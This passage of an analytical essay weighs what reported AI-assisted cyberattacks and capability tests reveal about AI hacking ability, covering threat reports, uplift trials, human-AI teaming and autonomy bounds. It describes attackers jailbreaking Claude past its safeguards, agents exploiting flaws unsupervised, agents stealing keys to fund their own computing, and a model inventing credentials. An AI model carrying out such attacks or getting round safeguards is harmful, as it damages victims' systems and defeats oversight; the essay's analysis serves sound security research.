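| Attacker's prompts or server files | Often | Yes, if they include prompts or agent records | Good evidence if the files are complete | Clues such as language and reused tools |
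| Victim's forensics | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes, by comparison with known groups |
| Government alert | Yes, if it covers a specific case | Depends on its source | Depends on its source | Sometimes, from secret intelligence |

Published indicators can also be wrong. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity firms* page, the company MeetingTV alleged that a December 2025 Koi Security report, prepared with AI's help, had wrongly tied MeetingTV's domain to malicious Chinese infrastructure. MeetingTV could dispute the claim because Koi had published the domain. If Koi had shared its indicators only with partners, they might have blocked a listed company without the company learning why.

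### Checking a test

A capability evaluation has an advantage over any record of a crime because somebody else can run it again. AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would do that only about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). If another laboratory ran the same model on the same range and it succeeded in only 3 of 12 runs, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the two laboratories would have to look for a difference in the scaffold, the budget or the network.

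In practice, few people could repeat the test, because they would need a copy of the range, the same scaffold and access to the model with its safeguards off. A developer may also test a version it never releases, so customers who later try to reproduce the score are using a different model.

Readers of a test result can ask much the same four questions as readers of a threat report. The tester's logs can show that the run took place, but outsiders also need to know exactly which version of the model ran. To judge how much the model did, they need to know what the staff and the scaffold contributed. RAND's researchers, for example, restarted a process that had hung. Readers don't have to work out who was responsible, because the tester is known, but they should know who designed and scored the test and whether those people had a stake in the result.

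Testers often keep their tasks private because, if they published them, later models might see the answers in training and pass without having the skill. The 50 hacking challenges that Google DeepMind bought from Pattern Labs were unpublished, for example. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. A scorer may reject correct solutions, which makes a dangerous model look safe, or may accept useless ones, as the automated judge did when it marked Claude's refusals as successful attacks. In Zero Energy, a set-up error gave the models a head start, and the public knows about it only because AISI disclosed it. A developer could let an outside group inspect its private tasks and a sample of the logs without publishing either.

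When a developer reports scores from its own tests, readers have to trust both the tests and the report. Graham told Congress that two years earlier models had been largely unable to complete most basic cybersecurity tasks, and that by 2025 they were beating humans in some head-to-head competitions. His team mainly evaluates Anthropic's own models, and outsiders could not rerun the team's internal tests. His claim about competitions is easier to check because other organisations run them. In Palisade's contests, the AI agents appeared on the same scoreboard as hundreds or thousands of human teams.

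People with no model to sell also test these systems. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. In that study, 82 per cent of the vulnerabilities the agent reported were valid. According to CyberScoop, an AI tool from the startup XBOW topped the leaderboards of companies such as HackerOne, which run schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. The software's owner normally decides whether a finding is genuine, and has no reason to pay for an invented one.

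In 2024, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could read source code and identify complex vulnerabilities. According to The Stack, the security researcher Sean Heelan examined Clinton's example and pointed out that the model seemed to have made up both the flaw and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience. Heelan could catch the error because Clinton had published an example he could examine, rather than just a score.

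Graham also asked Congress to expand government-led testing, such as that done by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and to establish it in law. Government testers don't have a product to sell, but they usually depend on developers for early access. A tester who could lose that access by publishing an unwelcome result is not fully independent, and a legal right to test would reduce this problem.

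### What publishers and critics stand to gain

A developer has reasons both to disclose misuse and to hide it. A threat report shows that the company monitors its users and that its model is powerful enough to be worth misusing. It can also support the company's policy aims. Graham used the same testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, and Anthropic used its GTG-1002 report to recommend that security teams adopt AI for defence. But Anthropic also disclosed in that report that attackers had got around Claude's safeguards, which a developer might prefer to keep private.

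*Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) quotes a complaint from David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. He said the press would report what criminals did with Claude without mentioning that the public knew only because Anthropic had investigated. He thinks companies will stop sharing such cases unless governments or others reward or require it. A developer that publishes many cases may have more misuse than its competitors, or it may only look harder and disclose more.

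Security vendors such as Check Point, Dream, NorForge and Volexity sell protection, so they benefit when attacks seem new and serious. Critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that regulators would shut down open-source models. Meta competed with Anthropic and had released open-weight models. Network defenders judge a threat report by whether it helps them block an attack, so a report without indicators of compromise fails their test even if it is accurate.

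None of this shows that anyone lied. LeCun's accusation is about Anthropic's motives, so it wouldn't answer any of the four questions about GTG-1002 even if he were right. A source's interests are more useful for deciding which of its statements to trust without further evidence. Anthropic had an obvious reason to call the campaign the first of its kind, but less reason to volunteer that Claude invented credentials and that most of the break-ins failed, so those admissions deserve more trust than the claim that the campaign was the first.

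### Counting cases that somebody chose

Anthropic's September 2026 report addresses part of the criticism of the earlier one. Martin points out that it includes indicators of compromise, unlike similar reports by OpenAI, and that security experts largely welcomed it. But he also notes that it gives no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects. Defenders can use the indicators to check individual attacks more easily, but without overall figures they still can't tell how common such attacks are.

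AI ran or coordinated most of the operations in Anthropic's report, but the company picked notable and novel cases, so the report doesn't show how many attackers let AI run an operation. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic found 1,000 operations, of which AI ran 50, and published the 20 most novel, of which AI ran 15. AI would have run 75 per cent of the published operations but 5 per cent of all those found.

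The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are a broader sample, but leaving out accounts with too little detail may have skewed it too. Someone who asked Claude only one or two malicious questions before being banned would probably not be included. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the least skilled users in the sample used about 16 different attack techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled. The gap may be small because AI gives beginners a wide range of techniques, as Anthropic suggests, but it may also be small because the sample left out beginners who did very little.

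*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an attempt to count across publishers. Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, runs this public database of cyberattacks since 2023 in which somebody reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. In Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, he says that he built it over a few weeks from published reports, and that it certainly contains omissions and mistakes. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 incidents, graded as follows:

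| Grade | What it requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that the attacker used AI, with evidence such as provider records, recovered prompts or forensic detail | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | The use of AI is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

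The grades concern only whether the attacker used AI, so a "confirmed" case may still leave open how much the AI did and who the attacker was. The label also doesn't require independent confirmation, so Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 could qualify based on the company's own statement and records.

Only 57 of the 289 incidents have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have reports from one, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. The "confirmed" group has 146 incidents, so even if it includes all 57, the other 89 lack a second independent publisher.

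The total also depends on what counts as an attack. The database includes voice-cloning scams and fake romances as well as network intrusions. Each entry is one operation, so a campaign against 100 companies counts the same as one attempted fraud. Microsoft and Anthropic also use different names for the group behind the hotel attacks, so a compiler who missed the connection between Microsoft's report and Anthropic's on GTG-20006 could enter one operation twice.

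Recorded incidents rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. According to the site, these counts include only what people noticed and wrote up. More companies may have been looking for AI by 2026, and someone who starts compiling incidents in 2026 will probably find recent reports more easily than old ones.

The share of attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself is less sensitive to the total amount of reporting. It rose from none of the 27 attacks in 2024 to 13 of 80 (16 per cent) in 2025 and 79 of 177 (45 per cent) in 2026. A rise that large probably reflects a real change, and it agrees with what Anthropic and several security firms describe. But this figure can also be inflated because publishers prefer novel attacks. By 2026 they had little reason to report a phishing email written with a chatbot, but they still reported attacks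 run by AI agents.

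## Does misuse show the least that AI can do?

Suppose we accept that a reported break-in happened and that the attackers used AI. We might then argue as follows:

1. The harm occurred.
2. A model made a necessary contribution to it.
3. People who misuse models get less out of them than a skilled operator would.
4. So the model can do at least this much, and probably more.

The argument is appealing because nobody can dismiss a real theft as an unrealistic test. Its conclusion, that AI can do at least this much and probably more, combines two claims that need different support. To support "at least this much", we need to know how much of the harm we can attribute to the model, and whether we mean the model alone or with somebody's help. Whether AI can probably do more depends on how unskillfully misusers use their models.

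### One success among many attempts

A successful attack proves that such an attack is possible, but we can't tell how often similar attacks would succeed unless we know how many attempts failed. In the GTG-1002 campaign, most attempts failed.

Even when we have a count, it can be hard to interpret. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI to build an automated tool that stole login details through a publicly known software flaw. The hacker scanned 9,180 machines and took credentials and source code from 54 of them, or 0.6 per cent. Many of the other machines may never have had the flaw, so the figure may reflect how common the flaw was more than how good the tool was. Anthropic tracked 42 targets of a lone hacktivist who attacked European political parties and related organisations, and found that he had got inside at least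 14, a third of them. He had chosen his targets and could try several ways into each, so his higher rate doesn't show that he was better at breaking in or had a better model.

Success against one target may also be a poor predictor of success against a harder one. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. He said he wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen ways to get it, and all of them failed.

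A low success rate matters much less to a thief who will steal from anybody than to a spy who wants one ministry's files.

Researchers can sometimes estimate reliability by staging an incident again. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) restaged a set of security incidents involving AI agents with five models. For each model, the study selected 7 to 11 incidents where the model had caused harm in at least two of its three main sessions. When these incidents were run again, the models caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of the further sessions. These aren't overall rates, because of how the incidents were selected, but they show that some incidents recur very reliably.

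Whether an incident recurred depended mostly on the environment and task, not the model. Most of these sessions had no attacker, so they resemble accidents more than misuse. If the same pattern holds for misuse, a known break-in is a good guide to attacks on similar networks but a much poorer guide to attacks on different ones.

### What would have happened without the model

Calling the model's contribution necessary is a claim about what would have happened without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a prominent definition of harm that relies on the same comparison, under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. By this definition, a model's help in stealing a database harmed the owner only if the owner would have been better off had the thief not had that help.

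"Without the model" can mean without that particular model or without any AI. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, reports what the security group Cisco Talos learned from attackers' records of their prompts. In one case, an attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and completed the task with an uncensored one. The model with safeguards was therefore unnecessary, though some model may have been needed. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider what attackers could do with the other models available. To estimate what AI has added to crime, the comparison has to be with what the same attackers would do without any AI, when they might buy a ready-made tool, hire somebody or take longer.

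An experiment can answer such questions with a control group. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of repairing security flaws, each participant works on two programs with a language model and two without, and has 30 minutes for each. Participants can use the web throughout, so the researchers can compare the same person with and without the model. To keep the comparison fair in their biology trial, Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block every known AI tool for the control group, including the AI summaries in search results.

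Investigators cannot assume that a model must have helped, because the results of such trials have varied too much and a model can also waste a user's time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials concerning biological and similar weapons. A 2024 exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and neither did an Anthropic trial in which 30 experts used Claude 3. A later trial found that people did 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

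Anthropic's investigators have no control group, so for speed, scale and depth alike they can observe only what happened with AI.

| Dimension | What investigators can see | What they have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | An attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours | How long the same attacker would have taken with ordinary tools |
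| Scale | One operator attacked about 30 companies in four days | How many he could have attacked with conventional scripts |
| Depth | A lone hacktivist exploited a previously undocumented flaw | Whether he could have found and used it himself, or bought an equivalent |

A person's conversations with the model provide some evidence about what they could have done without it. Someone who repeatedly asks why a simple command failed probably couldn't have finished the job alone, while someone who corrects the model's mistakes might have. But a professional may ask simple questions to save time, so this evidence is far weaker than a controlled comparison.

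Anthropic's own account suggests that AI was more often needed to cause harm on that scale than to cause that kind of harm at all. The attacks mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen credentials and known flaws, and none depended on an entirely new technique. AI increased the amount of work one person could do. If that account is right, the cases support a claim such as "one person with this model can attack dozens of companies at once" better than a claim that AI made a new kind of attack possible.

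Where experiments are impractical, researchers can try to estimate how risk differs with and without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) first uses threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the risk from attacks that involve little or no AI. It then uses models' benchmark scores and a structured survey of experts to estimate how AI changes each part of that risk. Critics can at least see which number they disagree with. But the experts are still estimating what they cannot observe, and as AI becomes routine among attackers, there will be less recent data on attacks without it.

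### How well misusers use a model

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that misusers get less out of a model than they could. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on difficult problems to be solved on paper or by computer. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet models working alone often did better than the people using them. In those cases autonomous capability (A) was higher than the novices' team capability (T), so the novices' results understated what the models could do.

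Criminals may use models better than these participants did. Most participants in the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers, while an attacker may be highly motivated. Many of the problems also asked participants to pick the correct statements from a list, a format that suits a model working alone. The result is weak evidence about physical laboratory work, where Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit on their main outcome.

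Biasini provides more direct evidence about attackers. The prompt logs came from machines running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and according to Axios the attackers had exposed them online by accident. Biasini concludes that skill "largely determines" how effectively attackers use AI and how much impact they have. Unskilled users could build malicious programs that technically worked but had limited functions, and could do little to improve them. Skilled users built complex tools and automated the search for unknown flaws. Another Cisco Talos publication, *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, describes the novices' malware as buggy.

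The logs came from people who made mistakes, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. That would make the gap between novices and the best attackers look smaller than it is. But Talos's way of assessing skill could make the gap look larger, because if analysts infer skill partly from the quality of what somebody built, skilled people will seem to build better things almost by definition. The hacker who scanned 9,180 machines stole from 54 real systems despite apparently limited skill, but Talos only assumed that this person was a novice-to-intermediate developer.

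### What the 832 banned accounts show

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts seems to contradict Talos. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100 by adding three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent was, technical sophistication, intelligence about the user, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm requested, and how risky the interface was |
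| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from automated safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or possible consequences |

Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues then removed that grade from the total score and checked how well it predicted the rest. The correlation was only 0.28, so assessed skill accounted for about 8 per cent (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a person used was also only weakly related to the score (r = 0.27). The median was 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues say might have suggested a mature and well-resourced operation five years ago.

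But the score measures how concerning an account was, not whether its attacks worked. The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they also want to flag people who have built working malware but have no known victim. In a hypothetical case, such a person might get 28 points for threat, 27 for vulnerability and 5 for impact, for a total of 60. The 54 accounts in the study that used AI to move between machines inside a network averaged 56.4, so someone with no known victim can score higher than someone who is already inside a company's systems.

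The correlation may also be low because skill is hard to assess from a chat log. If the errors in two measurements are independent of each other, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, the share of the variation in each that reflects real differences rather than error. Nobody has published these reliabilities for the 832 accounts. If both were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.28 would mean a true one of 0.56, which is no longer weak. But the errors may not be independent, because automated systems that judged the same activity produced both the skill grade and part of the remaining score. An account that looked more advanced than it was could have received too many points on both, which would make the observed correlation too high.

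It is also difficult to judge users' skill by how they use tools, because 80 per cent of the users misused Claude Code, in which the model itself writes and runs many of the commands. An impressive sequence of commands may therefore reflect the model's skill rather than the user's. Anthropic warned in its September 2026 report that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. If so, it is also weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

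Guru and colleagues also point out that leaving out the skill grade barely changed the ranking of the accounts (rank correlation 0.96). The ranking therefore hardly depends on that grade, but skill could still be important, since we would expect two scores that share most of their components to agree anyway.

Both studies can be right. A novice and an expert may ask a model for help with nearly the same range of techniques, but the expert may get far more of them to work. Guru and colleagues counted the techniques and rated how worrying the activity was, while Biasini looked at what people managed to build.

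They may also differ because the person who achieves most with a model is not always the one who gains most from it. Suppose an attack has ten stages. A novice completes one without a model and three with it, while an expert completes five without it and eight with it. The expert gets further, but the novice triples his result while she improves hers by only 60 per cent. Guru and colleagues conclude that assessed skill is a weak predictor of uplift, but their score doesn't estimate what each user could have done without AI, so it can't measure uplift in that sense.

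Talos therefore gives better evidence on whether skilled people achieve more with a model, even though Anthropic's study is more systematic. The correlation of 0.28 is a good reason not to assume that unskilled users are harmless, but it isn't a good reason to think that beginners get as much out of a model as experts do.

### Small teams, skilled people and states

Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its September 2026 report: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It cites the hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and a state espionage operator, each of whom ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also says that less sophisticated users can now have AI do the work that follows a break-in.

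Most of these cases are better evidence that attackers need fewer people than that they need less skill. One operation found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes it to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic's report says only that two of the operators were undergraduates. One of the two had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so he was not a beginner.

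The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates are a better example of AI replacing skill. According to Anthropic, the operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave the AI a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and left it to examine the system, write the scripts and keep trying.

If AI replaces skill in this way, the "probably more" in the argument becomes weaker. When a beginner only has to state a goal, an expert may have little to add, and what the beginner achieves may be close to the most anyone could get from the model. Schneier thinks this has only partly happened. He says models can increasingly act with minimal prompting but still do better when skilled attackers use them.

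Some people who misuse AI are already professionals, and we can't assume that an expert would have got much more out of the model than they did. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 built AI workflows for most stages of its operations, and the human operator stepped in mainly to refine them. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* reports that groups associated with China and North Korea have shown significant interest in using AI to find and exploit software flaws. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems with several agents.

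Even skilled attackers may leave some of a model's capability unused, because they can stop once they have what they want. Known misuse has also mostly involved weaker models than those in the latest tests. Neither of these reasons for expecting more capability than misuse has shown depends on the attacker lacking skill. The case that AI can probably do more is strongest when a beginner has used a model through a simple interface, and weakest when a well-funded team has spent months building a system around it.

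### A lower bound on the team

An accurate account of misuse does establish one thing. If somebody achieved a result with a model, then the best possible user of that model could achieve at least as much:

$$O \leq T^{*}$$

Observed misuse (O) cannot exceed the most that any person could achieve with the model (T*), so O ≤ T*. This holds whether or not the misuser needed the model's help, and however well they used it.

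A case of misuse is a safe lower bound on what a person and a model can achieve together, but it is sometimes uninformative about the model. If an expert breaks into a bank and uses a model only to correct the spelling in the ransom note, the lower bound still holds, but the break-in is almost no evidence of what AI can do.

The inequality also does not put a lower bound on autonomous capability. A model might, for example, carry out nine steps of a ten-step attack but need help with the fourth, where it mistakes an empty test database for the real one and is about to report that there is nothing to steal. The operator notices and points it to the right machine, and the model completes the remaining six steps. If it would have stopped without that correction, it could autonomously complete only the first three steps of this attack, even though it carried out nine.

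The model might also have checked its work a minute later, found the mistake and finished alone, in which case it could do all ten steps autonomously. The log would look the same in both cases, because the operator stepped in before anyone could see what the model would do. Only another run without the operator could show which case is true. Even if we knew that the model's contribution was necessary, we would not know that it was sufficient.

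Misuse can set a lower bound on autonomous capability when people don't intervene. The group that included the Chinese undergraduates had 13 AI agents that collected material from websites on a schedule, without supervision. This shows that the model and its scaffold could gather largely public information alone, but not that they could break into a network. Anthropic also notes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found, so those cases provide very little evidence of what the model could have done by itself.

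## Does misuse show the most that AI can do alone?

If people directed every step of some of the worst break-ins, perhaps they were making up for what the model couldn't do. This is the basis of the opposite argument:

1. In misuse, people supply things that the model lacks, such as goals, targets, accounts, money, checking and recovery from errors.
2. A model acting alone would have to supply them itself.
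3. So it could do no more alone than the misuse shows.

Commentators reasoned similarly after the GTG-1002 campaign. A month after Anthropic published its account, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* said that fully autonomous attacks remained out of reach because attackers still needed specialised tooling, human operators or jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). In November 2026, LB.ua's *Google* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on a Politico story, said that until then even the best models had often needed skilled hackers to steer them or correct their errors.

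A defender of the argument can add that attackers have an incentive to automate, because their time is worth money. If a model could do a task unaided, some attacker would let it, so the tasks people still do would be the ones models can't. One criminal may be slow to automate, but a great many have tried, so the most automated operation should be close to the limit of what models can do alone.

### Help before an attack and help during it

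The second premise is too broad. Autonomous capability (A) excludes only the help that people give after they start the model. If a person chooses the target, pays for the account and installs the tools, what the model then does by itself still counts towards A. Two of the three needs that Axios listed do not limit A. Specialised tooling is part of the scaffold, and a jailbreak gets around safeguards, which an evaluator can switch off. The third need, for human operators, is relevant to A only if they help after the model starts.

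| What people supply | When | Does it limit A? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and targets | Usually before the start | No |
| Accounts, money and tools | Usually before the start | Only if they run out and the model can't replace them |
| Permission to continue | During the attack | No, if the scaffold could grant it automatically |
| Checking and correction | During the attack | Yes, if the model would otherwise have failed |

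It is easy to mistake what a model was allowed to do alone for what it was able to do alone. An operator who insists on approving each theft may just be afraid of getting caught, and the model might have continued equally well if the software had approved everything automatically.

Agents can sometimes also obtain their own computing, so that their operator doesn't have to keep paying for it. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a campaign that Amazon's decoy systems recorded in October and early November 2026. Agents stole keys to AI services and used them to get the computing they needed to look for more keys. Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining", though somebody presumably set it up.

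By "alone", some people mean a model that attacks without anyone having asked it to, but misuse is poor evidence about that because the misuser supplies the goal. (When OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they did so during a test and without a human attacker.)

### Why A can be higher than O

Suppose we set aside everything that people supply in advance. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because all that the definitions give A and observed misuse (O) is a shared upper limit, the best that any person could achieve with the model (T*):

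$$A \leq T^{*} \qquad \text{and} \qquad O \leq T^{*}$$

The best user's results with a model don't determine whether a thief using it would get further than the model alone. If the best user could complete ten stages of an attack and a thief completed six, the model alone might complete three or nine.

We can get an upper bound on A from these definitions only if we also assume that the thief and the model were close to the best possible team. Then O is about equal to T*, and A can't be much higher than O because it can't exceed T*. But this assumption conflicts with the claim that misusers are unskilled. If they are unskilled, O is probably well below T*, so A could be much higher than O.

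Both conclusions can still be true. If a clumsy thief made one correction that the model needed to succeed, then A is below O and O is below T*. But the theft alone doesn't show that the model needed the correction.

The point about incentives is meant to supply the missing premise, and it is reasonable for some attackers. Cisco Talos found that skill largely determines what attackers get out of AI, so an intelligence service that has spent months on its system may be fairly close to the best that its model allows. But the point also depends on attackers knowing what their models can do. Palisade's researchers underestimated their own agent when they set the difficulty of a competition for it, and an attacker may likewise keep checking work that no longer needs checking. Even if a team got everything out of its model, its results would show the limit of that model only, and the misuse that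 Anthropic found mostly involved models weaker than Anthropic's best.

### When people hold a model back

A person can also make the result worse. The novices whom Zhang and colleagues tested on biology problems often did worse with a model than the model did by itself. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a 24-hour hacking competition on a university campus. The researchers gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 competitors. They also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 puzzles, in 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models. The puzzles were new and worth 7,700 points in total. The best combination scored 4,900 points, enough for second place, and used $96.32 worth of computing.

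Tang and colleagues also read the competitors' 2,299 messages. Many competitors gave the assistant too little information about the puzzle, and less experienced ones kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer. The researchers concluded that poor prompting often held teams back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. The autonomous agents avoided this problem because they wrote their own prompts and ran their own tools.

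The comparison is somewhat generous to the agents. Second place went to the best of 12 combinations, and the results varied sharply with the agent software. Of the 41 participants, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a competition. The assistant offered a range of models, so the people and the agents may have used different ones. A human team won, and people did better on some puzzles that required a lot of interaction with a live system. But the result shows that a person with a model can achieve less than a model with good agent software.

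Experiments in other fields suggest that this depends on who is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and combine the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, a person with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than a person alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). That was sometimes the person, so this doesn't show that people generally hold AI back.

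An earlier analysis by the same researchers covered 106 experiments. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it found that adding a person usually lowered performance when the AI was better at the task, but when the person was better, the two together outperformed either alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that badly designed collaboration can combine the weaknesses of people and machines.

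We should be careful about applying these averages to crime, because the results varied widely between experiments and most of the tasks were nothing like a break-in. Vaccaro and her co-authors also found better results when people and AI divided the work, as the larger criminal operations do. A thief who copies commands from a chat window is therefore more likely to limit what a model achieves than a group with its own automated system. But if models become better than people at more of the steps in an attack, A should exceed O more often.

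### Why the share of automated work misleads

Investigators often describe an attack by how much of the work AI did. Take an invented attack with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. The model does 18 of them and succeeds at each 95 per cent of the time. A person does the other two without error. If the steps are independent and nobody tries a failed step again, the chance of success is

$$0.95^{18} \times 1^{2} \approx 0.40$$

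Without the person, the result would depend on how well the model does the last two steps. We have no record of that, because the person always did them.

| Who does the last two steps | Success rate at each | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A person who makes no mistakes | 100% | 40% |
| The model | 95% | 36% |
| The model | 30% | 3.6% |
| A person who makes mistakes | 80% | 25% |

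If a person does two of an attack's 20 steps, the attack is 90 per cent automated, but that figure doesn't show how well the model would do alone. The model might hardly need the person, or it might fail 96 times in 100 without them. If the person makes mistakes, the model might even do better alone, with a 36 per cent chance of success instead of 25 per cent. Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign has the same limitation.

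Knowing which steps people kept for themselves would help to estimate what the model can do alone. If they kept the steps it did worst, its success rate at those steps is probably closer to 30 per cent. If they kept the steps where a mistake would do them the most harm, such as deciding whether to risk discovery by stealing data, the model might do those steps well. GTG-1002's operators kept both kinds. They authorised the riskiest steps and checked for results that Claude had made up.

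A model that rarely succeeds can still do a lot of harm if it attacks enough targets. Suppose a person has time to help a model with 50 attacks a week, each with a 40 per cent chance of success. On average, 20 would succeed. If the model alone attacked 1,000 targets a week with a 3.6 per cent chance at each, the average would be 36. The person makes each attack far more reliable but limits how many there can be. So even if people are essential to success against a particular target, a model without them may do more damage overall.

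### What people still did in 2026

In the Russian espionage group GTG-20006, human operators chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material. According to Anthropic, the group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Its AI workflows set up servers, sent phishing emails, watched for successful break-ins and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operators stepped in mainly to revise the workflows' instructions.

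The operator's revisions may be a small share of the work, but their importance depends on how often they happened. If the operator revised an instruction once and the workflow then ran for a month, the new instruction became part of the scaffold, and the month's work is good evidence of A. If the workflow needed a revision for every unfamiliar network, the operator was correcting it throughout. Anthropic doesn't say how many revisions there were. It also describes the AI as moving through victims' networks "under the actor's direction", so we can't assume the model did this part alone. The group's automatic rebuilding of detected malware is a clearer case of autonomous work.

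The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, were less careful and apparently less knowledgeable. After one of them breached a software provider, the operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work". People still ran both the schemes that tricked employees into giving access and the extortion that followed.

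The case is more informative about A because the affiliates often did not understand the systems they had entered, so they can't have corrected many of the model's technical mistakes there. They could still have noticed an obvious failure, such as an empty file, and told the agents to try again. A break-in by a professional may be more impressive, but the professional could have corrected the model's mistakes at any point.

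Some parts of these operations ran unsupervised. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, had agents find and exploit flaws in a target's web applications without a person watching. The Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates left its agents searching for new flaws while its members were away. Anthropic doesn't report how often GTG-50020's unsupervised agents broke in.

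Security firms describe a similar division of labour. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, covers a ransomware attack in which a person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, and AI agents carried them out. The intrusion took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would have needed about two weeks. The agents also wrote the victim an 80-page report on its security failings. Some of the evidence comes from the attacker's own account during ransom negotiations, which may be exaggerated, but Unit 42 also found traces of several agents sharing files. The agents must have provided most of the speed, but the time saved is little evidence of whether they would have got as far without the person's decisions.

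In September 2026, Google reported an attack in which the AI received most of its known help beforehand. According to ITPro, a criminal gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and prepared instructions, then used it to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. The instructions may have contained considerable expertise, but a model that needs only a prompt and instructions at the start is acting autonomously in the sense used here.

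### exploit_agent

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system, called exploit_agent, that went from finding a flaw to attacking it without human involvement. Google had found it on a server that its operator had left exposed. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, the system's agents used newly released security updates to work out which flaws the updates fixed, then wrote and ran code to exploit those flaws. Google said that it had seen attackers automate this work "without a human in the loop for the first time".

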